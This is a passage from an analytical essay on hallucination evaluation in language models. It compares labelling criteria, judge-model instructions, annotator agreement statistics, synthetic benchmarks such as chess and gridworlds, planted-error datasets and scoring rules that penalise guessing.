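Of these four cases, the criteria disagree only on the last, a correct answer with a true addition. (The formulas also treat vague remarks differently. "The town was proud of it" has no support in the reference, but it isn't specific enough to count against the answer under $y_{\text{fact}}$.)

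Some people who care about truth would not accept the second row. *HalluScore* instructs its annotators to label an otherwise acceptable answer "no hallucination" even if part of it is inaccurate, and to record the inaccurate words separately, so they would pass the answer with the chapel. Benchmark designers who aim at factual correctness therefore still have to decide whether one false detail makes an otherwise correct answer count as a hallucination.

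### How detector papers made their labels

Researchers who test detectors have mostly just compared answers with references. Valjakka and colleagues describe several papers from 2024, some of which apply the ROUGE-L thresholds mentioned earlier (0.3 or 0.5) and some of which measure how similar two sentences are in meaning. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one. Valjakka and colleagues class all these rules as versions of faithfulness because none requires evidence beyond the reference.

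Word overlap is a poor test even of faithfulness. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that outputs "23 episodes" for the length of a television season when the reference is "24 episodes". The phrases share one of their two words, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.5, which meets the minimum of 0.5 needed to pass. Another model outputs "elevation" when asked for something a topographic map shows. The answer is fine, but it scores 0 because the reference is "relief".

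Ji and colleagues reported in their 2022 survey that the traditional metrics correlated poorly with human judgments of hallucination, but *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) still counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. Other papers have switched to judge models. *CHORD* (2026), which introduces a new detector, says it uses one because overlap labels are too noisy. But a judge model's instructions have to define what counts as a hallucination.

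### Nine hundred answers

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question.

One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference first and then Wikipedia or a web search when the reference didn't settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271. The automatic labels came from seven judge models, an entailment model and several similarity measures, including ROUGE-L.

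The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected if both labellers flagged answers at random, each at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people's labels had a kappa of 0.808.

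GPT-5.4 did much worse on Llama's answers when its instructions defined hallucination as a lack of support. The human annotator had labelled 134 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 missed one of these and flagged 110 answers that the annotator had accepted. The two agreed on 133 hallucinated answers and 56 acceptable ones, so $p_o = 189/300 = 0.63$.

GPT-5.4 flagged 243 answers in all, or 81%, against the annotator's 44.7%. By chance, both would flag an answer $0.81 \times 0.447$ of the time and both would accept it $0.19 \times 0.553$ of the time, which gives $p_e \approx 0.467$. Then

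$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.63 - 0.467}{1 - 0.467} \approx 0.31.$$

Agreement of 63% may sound tolerable, but a judge that never flagged anything would have reached 55%.

The error counts in the study also show what hallucination rate each method would have reported for each model:

| Source of labels | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
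| GPT-5.4, faithfulness instructions | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness instructions | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness instructions | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Entailment model | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% |

Gemma hallucinates about 25% less than Mistral according to the human labels, but about 12% more according to ROUGE-L, which also reverses the order of all three models. I don't think the reversal itself means much, since the three ROUGE-L rates are only ten answers apart and the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each model. But ROUGE-L did fail to detect a difference of 13 percentage points in the human labels.

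The methods also make different kinds of errors. The entailment model's errors were nearly all false positives (468 of 474). This isn't surprising, because the model had to determine whether the reference implied the answer, and a reference that says only "1911" implies almost nothing about a library. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, produced false positives and false negatives in fairly even numbers.

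ROUGE-L's errors were mostly missed hallucinations, with 195 false negatives and 63 false positives. In *The Illusion of Progress*, ROUGE-L instead flagged far too many answers, probably because the threshold there was higher, at 0.3. Valjakka and colleagues' tuning typically chose 0.07 for Llama and Gemma. With a one-word reference, a correct answer can be up to 27 words long and still pass at 0.07, but only up to five words long at 0.3. The lower threshold accepts longer true answers, but also false ones that share a few words with a longer reference. No threshold did well, and kappa stayed below 0.5 even with the best one for each model.

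### Changing the instructions

The faithfulness instructions define a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and they forbid outside knowledge. The factual-correctness instructions classify a claim as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference, contradicts itself or gets a specific detail wrong. They state that a claim's absence from the reference is not a contradiction.

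This change had a large effect on GPT-5.4. Under the faithfulness instructions, it flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted, including all but three of Mistral's. Under the factual-correctness instructions, it flagged only 76 of them. Its kappa rose from 0.306 to 0.779 on Llama's answers and from 0.021 to 0.619 on Mistral's.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less. It flagged 84 of the accepted answers under the first instructions and 54 under the second, and its kappa on Llama's answers rose from 0.712 to 0.764. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that a judge's capability doesn't determine which criterion it applies, but they don't settle what causes the difference.

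Under the faithfulness instructions, Claude's labels were closer to the truth about the answers than GPT-5.4's, possibly because Claude was more lenient than the instructions allowed. Taken literally, those instructions require a judge to flag true additions, so GPT-5.4 may have followed them more closely. Without human labels for faithfulness, which the study doesn't have, we can't tell which model was the better judge under those instructions.

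The two sets of instructions also differ in form, since the factual-correctness version leads the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions. To separate form from content, Valjakka and colleagues wrote the two missing combinations and ran all four with a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini. These are the kappas over all 900 answers:

| Criterion | Short instructions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
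| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

The criterion matters much more than the form. The experiment is well designed, but the human annotators were applying factual correctness and the new instructions restate their guidelines, so we'd expect any judge that can follow the instructions to agree with the annotators more often. The improvement shows that the judge can apply the criterion, but it can't establish whether the criterion is the right one.

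The improvement came with more missed hallucinations. With short instructions, GPT-5-mini missed 13 of the 401 hallucinated answers under faithfulness and 67 under factual correctness. A judge that accepts true additions to the reference has to distinguish them from false ones, so its labels depend partly on its own knowledge. It wouldn't need that knowledge to catch a false detail if it flagged everything absent from the reference.

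Smaller judges did worse. Under the factual-correctness instructions, Llama-3-8B correctly labeled six simple test cases, including a true addition and a false one, but missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers. Even GPT-5-mini's kappa changed, from 0.756 to 0.811, when the researchers reran it with the same instructions on the same Llama answers.

### Removing the additions

If faithfulness labels go wrong because of true additions, deleting the additions should fix many of the labels. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each answer down to its core only by deleting words. People who couldn't see the labels checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs.

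In one of these pairs, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through. The model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the state of Victoria. Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5-mini flagged the full answer but accepted the shortened one.

Across all the pairs, the false-positive rate fell from 52.9% (73 answers) to 23.2% (32 answers). Forty-five answers changed from flagged to accepted, and only four changed from accepted to flagged. Because the two answers in each pair share the same question, reference and judge, this comparison is much better evidence than a correlation between length and labels would be.

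This result doesn't quite show that true facts caused the flags. The deletions cut the average answer from 48 words to 16, and some of the deleted text consisted of disclaimers about being an AI or general advice. A further test could separate length from content by replacing the additions with equally long text that only repeats the core answer. Something other than the additions must also explain why GPT-5-mini still flagged 32 answers after the deletions.

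### What bad labels do to detector scores

Label errors don't necessarily make a comparison of detectors unfair. Suppose half the answers are really false and each label has the same probability $p$ of being wrong, whatever the answer looks like. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will then appear to have

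$$A' = (1-2p)A + p.$$

With 10% of labels wrong, detectors with true scores of 0.80 and 0.70 would appear to score 0.74 and 0.66, but their ranking would not change.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the ranking of detectors can change when the labels and a detector share a bias. Their main example is answer length. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities that the model assigned to each word it wrote, and treats a low product as a sign of hallucination. Each probability is below 1, so every extra word lowers the product, and the detector is biased against long answers just as overlap labels are.

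Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven labelling rules, and the ranking of the detectors changed with the rule. Detectors that only measured answer length were competitive under overlap labels but came last under labels from judge models. People also labelled 450 answers, and the judge models' labels agreed best with theirs.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that, on Mistral's answers to search queries, answer length alone scored 0.934 under overlap labels, higher than every proper detector in the comparison, but only 0.634 under a judge's labels. The paper's new detector, based on the model's internal activity, fell from 0.925 to 0.678, and the paper presents this drop as a case of overlap labels misleading researchers during development.

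Its abstract reports performance drops of "up to 45.9%", which refers to the fall in perplexity's score from 0.852 to 0.584 on the same answers. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower score. Measured from the original score, the drop is about 31%, which is still large.

The choice of labels also changes how accurate the answering model appears to be. Mistral got 7.8% of the search queries right according to overlap labels and 39.0% according to the judge. When the prompt included five examples of very short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. The gap shrank by more than half, which fits the idea that answer length causes much of it.

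To check the labels, three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers flagged by ROUGE-L really were wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by the judge. The researchers deliberately picked answers on which the two methods conflicted, so these percentages wouldn't hold for a random sample. (The study also counts refusals as hallucinations, which Valjakka and colleagues don't.)

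Researchers can make a detector look much better by choosing which labelling rule to test it against. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately, picking the rule that most favoured each detector. Perplexity was among the top three detectors in 12.5% of their tests when they used a reference set of judge labels, and in 44.4% when they chose the rule to help it. They recommend scoring detectors separately against several judges with different instructions and averaging the results, and find that using four judges roughly halves the random variation. Averaging works well against the quirks of individual judges, but if every judge has instructions to flag unsupported claims, the average will contain the same bias.

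### Other metrics, other kinds of text

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a wider range of metrics on dialogue as well as question answering, using responses from 37 models. Most metrics agreed with human labels on some datasets but not on others. On a scale where chance is 0.50, a measure of how similar the response is in meaning to its source scored 0.83 on one set of questions but 0.43 on one set of dialogues. A classifier trained on dialogue did well on the benchmark closest to its training data and fell below chance on another. GPT-4 as a judge had the highest average, 0.74, but its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

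The metrics also agreed poorly with one another, and some of the agreement was spurious. On two dialogue datasets, two of the metrics labelled every response as hallucinated. Most responses in those datasets were hallucinated, so these metrics matched the labels of better ones most of the time without detecting anything. Kappa would be 0 in such cases, because a method that flags everything agrees with another only as often as expected by chance.

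These results are weaker evidence about factual errors than they may appear. In several of the datasets, a response counts as faithful if a given source supports it, so a metric that agrees with human judgment agrees about support. Such a metric could score well and still flag every true claim that an answer about Velmora adds to the source. The inconsistency between datasets may come partly from differences in what the annotators were looking for, as well as from any weakness in the metrics.

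### When is a flagged truth a mistake?

Valjakka and colleagues describe the false positives of faithfulness labels as measurement error, but only if the benchmark is supposed to measure factual correctness. They add that faithfulness can be the right target elsewhere.

Readers of a summary may need to know about any unsupported addition, even a true one. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) studies faithfulness to the input, so its researchers labelled 540 outputs for faithfulness by hand, adjusted the automatic judge's instructions so that its verdicts matched those labels, and checked it on another 108 outputs. The judge would therefore be wrong to accept a true statement that wasn't in the input.

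Faithfulness labels for ordinary questions seem difficult to defend in the same way. A model that summarises a document is given the document and is supposed to stick to it. But a model that answers a question about Velmora never sees the reference, which contains only "1911" because that is enough to check the date. Few people have any reason to care whether an answer stays within a text that the model couldn't read, so the measurement-error reading looks right for open questions with short references.

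The best defence of faithfulness labels is that checking every added detail takes a lot of work, and flagging them all will rarely be wrong if nearly all of them are false. That was roughly the case for the summaries Maynez and colleagues studied in 2020, but the defence gets weaker as models make more true additions. Valjakka and colleagues tested three small models from 2024, so faithfulness labels may well be a worse guide to the errors of current models.

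Factual correctness, as Valjakka and colleagues define it, can give an answer the wrong label when the reference is wrong. Suppose the reference gives 1911 as the year a library opened, but it really opened in 1912. A model that answers "1912" contradicts the reference, so $y_{\text{fact}}$ marks a true answer as hallucinated. If we read "false" in the formula literally, "1911" is also a hallucination, so no year can pass. In practice "1911" would pass, because the annotators start from the reference and look elsewhere only when it doesn't settle whether the answer is correct.

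This hardly affects the comparison of judges, since such errors are presumably rare compared with GPT-5.4's 381 false positives. It matters more for strong models. If 3% of a benchmark's references were wrong, a model that answered every question truthfully would still get a hallucination rate of 3%.

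## Can human judgment or an artificial world settle the labels?

Any source used to correct a label may itself need checking against another source, and this process has no natural end. Successive corrections can improve a measure, but benchmark designers have to stop at some point and publish their labels. Some have people label the answers and treat those labels as final. Others build a small artificial world and decide all its facts themselves.

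### An annotation guide is also a labelling rule

People understand "hallucination" differently, so designers give their annotators a written guide. For their 900 human labels, Valjakka and colleagues used a guide in which each label covers the whole answer, so one false detail makes an otherwise correct answer a hallucination. Annotators may use the reference answer, the web and an AI fact-checker, but they may not base a label on the fact-checker alone. "I am not sure" doesn't count as a hallucination, and a vague answer counts only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific falsehood.

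Other teams decide these matters differently. *CrossHallu* (2026) studies whether signs of hallucination inside a model carry over between languages. It counts a response as a hallucination if the response is incorrect, fabricated or unsupported relative to the question and reference. Under that rule, an annotator could flag the true remark that the Velmora library opened in a former grain store.

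The label also depends on the rule for combining several people's opinions. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examines standardised versions of two older sets of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C, each with labels from three experts. A SummEval summary passes only if all three experts give it the top score for consistency with the article. In QAGS-C, a sentence passes if at least two of the three accept it, and a summary passes if all its sentences do. Suppose two experts accept everything in a summary and the third objects to one sentence. The summary counts as hallucinated under SummEval's rule but passes under QAGS-C's.

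So human labels still leave open whether a benchmark measures hallucination or defines it. An operationalist can define "hallucinated" as "flagged by these people under this guide", just as they could define it by a judge model and its instructions. People can check facts outside the reference and notice when a rule gives an absurd result, but this is an advantage only if the guide lets them act on what they notice.

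### What agreement between annotators shows

Researchers usually defend human labels by reporting how often two annotators agreed. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that repeating a procedure gives the same result. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the labels measure what we want to measure, because two annotators can agree perfectly while measuring something else.

Imagine that Velmora's designer wants to count false answers, but writes a guide that tells annotators to flag any detail missing from the reference. Two careful annotators label 100 answers. Thirty give a wrong date, 40 give the right date and add something true about the building, and 30 give only the right date. Both annotators flag only the first two groups, so their kappa is 1 and the benchmark's hallucination rate is 70%, even though only 30% of the answers contain a falsehood. A third annotator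 wouldn't help, because they would follow the same guide.

If every answer really is either a hallucination or not, a short formula shows what agreement leaves out. Let $d$ be the share of answers on which the two annotators differ, and $s$ the share that both get wrong. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they differ, so their average error rate is

$$e = \frac{d}{2} + s.$$

Agreement statistics depend on $d$ but not on $s$. In the Velmora example, $d$ is 0 and $s$ is 0.4. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators differed on 29 of 300 answers, so their average error rate was at least 4.8%. It could be higher, because the agreement figure doesn't limit how many mistakes the annotators share.

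The 29 differences weren't spread evenly across the three question sets. The annotators differed on 14 of 99 answers for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, 9 of 99 for TriviaQA, and 6 of 102 for HotpotQA, which mostly asks for a specific fact. With so few cases, the gap may partly be chance, but it makes sense that people find it harder to judge whether an explanation is false than whether a name is.

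*Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, reports much higher agreement. Two annotators labelled the answers of 17 models, with kappas from 0.94 to 0.98. Their guide, like *HalluScore*'s, classed a hesitant wrong answer as an error rather than a hallucination. The kappas are good evidence that people can apply this distinction consistently, but consistent labels don't settle whether a hesitant false date is a hallucination.

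High agreement on one label also doesn't guarantee high agreement on a more detailed one. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, experts labelled the answers and reviewers then checked them independently. Their kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 on the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 on the narrow type. The last figure is therefore the relevant one for a claim that a model mostly makes one narrow type of error.

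### When experts disagree

Annotators with relevant training also disagree. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds assessed a tenth of the material in *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning. They disagreed on 3.8% of the labels for whether the final answer was correct, and on 6.8%, 8.5% and 9.0% of the labels for whether each of three reasoning stages contained a hallucination. The kappas for those stages were 0.86, 0.82 and 0.82, which most researchers would consider good. Still, if two models' hallucination rates differ by only a few points, the difference could depend as much on who evaluated them as on the models themselves.

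Some of this disagreement may not be error. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) points out that a patient can have several conditions at once and that the same symptoms often fit several diagnoses. It cites a study of ChatGPT's cancer treatment recommendations in which three oncologists fully agreed in only 61.9% of cases, though they were judging whether the advice fitted clinical guidelines, not labelling hallucinations. If two reasonable doctors can recommend different treatments, forcing a single label on the answer hides that the question is open. The formula above doesn't apply to such cases, because it assumes that one annotator must be wrong.

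Another way to handle disagreement is to have more people review the disputed cases. Atasoy and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find unsupported content in the SummEval and QAGS-C summaries. Two reviewers then examined all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 of 242 SummEval cases in which the models and the original label didn't all agree. When both models opposed the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. Before discussing their differences, the reviewers agreed with each other on 88% and 83% of the cases.

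Atasoy and colleagues conclude that a single round of annotation may not be enough for a task like this, which seems right. But the study is weaker evidence that the original experts were wrong. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, both computer scientists, and they applied their own definitions of hallucination. They could also see the models' reasons and the exact words the models objected to, which makes it easy to find an objection convincing. On SummEval, they sided with the models in all 34 cases where both models found a hallucination and the original label did not, but in only 21 of the 29 cases where the label recorded a hallucination and both models found none. *CrossHallu* avoided this problem by hiding the judge model's label from its annotator.

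The review also skipped every summary on which the models and the original label agreed, so it would have missed any mistake common to all three. When the two reviewers couldn't settle a case by discussion, it was decided by a majority of five votes, two of which came from the language models. The researchers were then checking human labels against machine labels, whose accuracy other researchers judge by comparing them with human labels.

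### A physician who scored worse than the chatbot

Labels can also fail when subject experts are brought in too late. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, May 2025), a position paper, describes how this happened with the researchers' own set of 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions and their answers, but the researchers wrote the medical questions from public sources, and a physician supplied only the answers.

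The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. An automated evaluator then gave every answer, human or machine, 12 scores, including a total hallucination score. The experts' answers were meant to serve as the truth, and the model was expected to score worse. On voting, the experts scored slightly better, at 9.2 against the model's 11.0. On medicine, the physician's answers were rated considerably more hallucinated than the model's.

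The main reason was a count of statements that could be read as factual claims, which averaged 14.9 for the physician and 5.0 for the model. The physician also made more speculative statements and cited no evidence, while the model's answers averaged 1.8 references to evidence. He explained that doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients. When pressed on what he would cite if he had to, he answered "med school". Norman and colleagues conclude that hallucination metrics lack validity unless experts are involved at an early stage.

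The case is good evidence against those metrics. If a score rates a competent doctor's ordinary way of talking as more hallucinated than a chatbot's, it probably measures style. Four of the 12 scores were zero for every source in both subjects, and Norman and colleagues suggest they were designed to detect features of fiction. The scores also fit badly with the paper's own definition, which exempts statements with suitable qualifications. A doctor who says "it's possible you have this, let's run some tests" has qualified the claim, yet the speculation score counts this kind of language.

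The study is weaker evidence about *when* experts should join, because it had only one physician and the two subjects differed in more than the timing. The law determines who can register to vote in Arizona, but one of the medical questions was whether someone had psoriatic arthritis, which nobody can tell from joint pain and swollen fingers alone. Early advice from a doctor might have removed that question or established what counts as support for a diagnosis, but it might not have fixed metrics that were unsuitable for either subject. Norman and colleagues also assume that the physician's answers were correct. That's reasonable when the alternative is GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is another point at which people chose to stop checking.

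Doctors have also scored poorly under a human annotation guide. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts checked patient summaries against one part of the hospital record and found 286 "hallucinations" in 100 summaries written by doctors and 114 in 100 generated by language models. Before reconciling their labels, the experts agreed on only about half of the items they marked in the doctors' summaries. The doctors presumably knew things about their patients that were elsewhere in the record, so the labels don't show that they invented anything. The labels may still be useful for finding text that a model shouldn't learn to imitate, since a model that sees only part of the record would have to make up the rest.

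Experts who understand the subject can give consistent labels and check facts that no reference contains. Validating their labels requires separate evidence that the annotation guide describes the right construct and that the experts don't share a mistake.

### A world with nothing left to look up

The designer of an artificial world doesn't have to find out what is true in it. Liu and colleagues, who define a hallucination as a claim that is false relative to a chosen reference world, illustrate this with chess. The rules and a particular position make up the world. A program describes the position in words or lists the moves that led to it, and another generates questions, such as whether Black can give checkmate in one move. Suppose the model replies that White can capture Black's queen on the next move. A chess program checks the legal moves, finds a pawn in the way, and labels the claim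 false.

This ends the regress for claims of that kind. The position stored in the program is the position itself, not a record of it, so it can't be wrong in the way an archive can be wrong about when a library opened. The program could still have a bug, but anyone can test it against the rules of chess.

The designer can also change one thing at a time, for example by showing a model the same position with or without its move history, or with misleading commentary. The program can produce new positions so that models can't have memorised the answers, whereas nobody can produce a new history for a real town.

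*HalluWorld*, the benchmark that puts this idea into practice, has three environments:

- **Gridworlds** are small game-like maps with keys, doors, fire and floods. There are 33 levels and 839 questions, such as how many blue balls are visible or whether the agent can still reach the exit. Some levels include notice boards that lie, and the rule is that a model should trust what it has observed.
- **Chess** has seven kinds of question, each asked about 50 positions. The positions come from online puzzles, followed by 14 random legal moves to take them somewhere unfamiliar. Some questions ask whether a piece is defended. Others give a long list of moves without a board and ask how many pieces one side has lost.
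- **Terminal tasks** use records of an AI agent doing software work by typing commands into a computer. There are 529 questions about 110 tasks, such as which command changed a file.

A program compares each answer with the stored one, so the scoring needs no judge model. These are some of the hallucination rates, with "thinking" marking models that could reason at length before answering:

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
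|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 (thinking) | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

Opus does slightly better than o3 in the gridworlds but makes 12 times as many errors in chess. Kimi does better than GPT-4o in two environments and much worse in the third. Part of the gap between the thinking models and the rest may come from the test, which allowed thinking models far more text. But this can't explain why the ranking of Opus and o3 changes, since both had the larger allowance.

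Controlled changes also produced some surprising results. In one gridworld level, Opus 4.6 without thinking had an error rate of 28.4% when it had to work out the rules from what happened, and 42.0% when a notice board stated the rules accurately. Because the layout was the same, this is far better evidence of the notice board's effect than a comparison between two benchmarks would be.

### What the board doesn't settle

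*HalluWorld* aims to make labels certain by construction, but this is only partly true of the terminal tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote those questions and their reference answers from the recorded files and commands. It also rated how answerable and difficult each question was, and the researchers kept the ones it rated as fully answerable and hard. One question concerns a script that saved a model's weights without ever training it, and asks whether the weights reflect the training data. Working out the right answer means understanding what the code does, and a language model can get that wrong. The files are real and fixed, but the answer key is another set of judgments that someone could check. (GPT-5.5 may have benefited from an answer key written by a related model, although it also came first in the other two environments, where programs determined the answers.)

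The chess board can prove that an answer is false without proving that it is a hallucination in the usual sense. If a model follows 80 chess moves and reports five captures instead of six, its answer is false, but many people would call this a counting mistake and reserve "hallucination" for something like an invented court case. *HalluWorld*'s definition counts the mistake as a hallucination. That is a legitimate stipulation, and more explicit than most, but the label is certain only if one accepts the definition.

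Checking free text still requires human judgment. If a model writes "White's queen is in some danger and the b-pawn looks weak", someone has to decide which claims this makes before a chess program can check them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that how to extract claims remains the designer's choice, and warn against treating "X is likely true" as if it meant "X is true". *HalluWorld* avoids the difficulty by requiring short answers in a fixed form. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also prevents models from adding details, and unrequested false details are a large part of what worries people about hallucination.

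The hardest thing to establish is whether *HalluWorld*'s results apply elsewhere. In a chess question, the prompt contains everything the model needs. A model asked when the Velmora library opened, without search tools, has to recall the date from training or recognise that it can't. A model could do the first task very well and the second badly. *HalluWorld* does not test whether its scores predict errors on open questions.

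There is reason to doubt that the results would transfer easily, because they don't even carry over well from one gridworld test to another. In a separate experiment, one model walked through the levels and others answered questions about what had been visible along the way. When they answered without having taken part in the walk, GPT-5.5 got 40.7% wrong and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. In the main gridworld test, their error rates were 5.0% and 28.1%. When the models answered as part of the ongoing walk, GPT-5.5's error rate fell to 27.4%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. The routes and questions differed between the two tests, so the figures don't contradict each other. But someone who had seen only the main results would have expected a large gap between the two models in every version.

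### Planted errors

Designers can get some of the certainty of an artificial world with ordinary text by inserting a mistake into a correct passage. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) started with answers from TruthfulQA and human-written summaries of conversations, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. A language model then introduced one hallucination into each text by replacing a name or other entity, changing a relation such as the order of two events, or adding an unsupported statement.

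In the Velmora example, the original might be "The library opened in 1911" and the edited version "The library opened in 1912". The designer knows exactly which word changed, but the edit creates a false sentence only if the original was true. If the original had a misprint and the library opened in 1912, the planted "hallucination" would correct it. Abdaljalil and colleagues define a hallucination as content that the original text doesn't support, so the label would still be right by their definition, even though the edited date would be true.

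People also had to decide whether to accept each edit and its label. Two native speakers of each language compared the originals with the edited versions, without knowing what kind of error each edit was supposed to contain. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. They rejected many of the Hindi and Turkish edits, mostly because changing a relation had made the sentence ungrammatical.

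Abdaljalil and colleagues then showed 14 models each original beside its edited version and asked which of the three kinds of error the edited version contained. GPT-4o did best in every language and on both tasks. On English questions it scored 88.6%, identifying 96.1% of the replaced entities but only 74.4% of the added statements. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors, and Abdaljalil and colleagues say this may have helped it to recognise them.

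These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would detect hallucinations in practice. A reader who asks a chatbot about Velmora doesn't have the correct answer to compare with the reply, and wouldn't need a detector if they did. Every pair in the test also contained an error, so a model could score 100% and still flag every correct answer outside the test.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make unprompted. An editing model changes one detail and leaves the rest of the text accurate, so a false date may clash with the details around it. A model that gets the date wrong by itself may go on to invent a mayor and a ceremony that fit the date. This difference matters most for detectors that rely on the probability a model assigns to its own words. The model may assign a low probability to an error planted by another model, whereas its own errors were, almost by definition,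 probable enough for it to generate. Abdaljalil and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of error, but a researcher could run the same detectors on planted and spontaneous errors about the same questions and check whether the same detectors perform best on both.

Planted errors, like the edited dates in the small network of predictions earlier, are better suited to testing a labelling rule. An artificial world allows a broader version of this test. A designer could have models write ordinary commentary on chess positions, ask a judge or human annotators to label it, and then check their labels on the clear claims against the board. This would reveal mistakes that annotators share, which measuring their agreement can't. It wouldn't show whether they can correctly label claims about the real world, such as when a library opened.

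## Do hallucination metrics tell false assertion from admitted ignorance?

The three formulas applied earlier to the SimpleQA results gave different sizes for the gap between two models. They can also rank models differently, because they differ in how they count declined questions. Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions about Velmora. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to 70.

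| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10% | 10% |
| questions attempted | 17% | 33% |
| questions not answered correctly | 20% | 12.5% |

Each row gives a rate that someone might reasonably want to know. Both models give false answers to 10% of all questions. When they do answer, model B's answers are twice as likely to be false as model A's. Among the questions each model fails to answer correctly, A gives a false answer more often than B does.

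The last row comes closest to measuring a habit of bluffing, but it sorts questions by whether the model was right, was wrong or declined, not by what the model knew. Model B could be model A with 30 of its correct answers withheld, which would lower the rate from 20% to 12.5% even though the model stated the same ten falsehoods. If model A instead learned the answers to 30 of the questions it now declines, it would have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined, and its rate would rise to 50%. The rate also excludes lucky guesses, because the formula counts them as knowledge.

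A designer who publishes the three counts lets readers work out whichever share they need.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a false answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards hallucination. A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. In their example, a model that always admits when it is unsure scores lower than a copy that guesses instead.

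Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Because developers want high scores on these tests, Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few hallucination benchmarks would change much.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

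$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q>t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (At 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) Some school exams have long worked like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Whatever the penalty, model A beats model B by 30 points, because they make the same number of mistakes and A gets 30 more questions right.

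Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the confidence threshold because the model otherwise has no information about how much risk is acceptable. They also want to add the threshold to mainstream tests, such as SWE-bench, in which models fix software, so that these tests no longer lower a model's score for admitting uncertainty.

The same idea could help validate a metric if a tester asked the same questions at several thresholds. If a model's abstentions reflect what it knows, it should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises and get a larger share of those right. A model that has learned only to say "I don't know" more often would answer fewer questions but be no more accurate on the rest. Kalai and colleagues call the desirable pattern "behavioral calibration" and leave open whether existing models have it.

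### Can better grading fix the problem?

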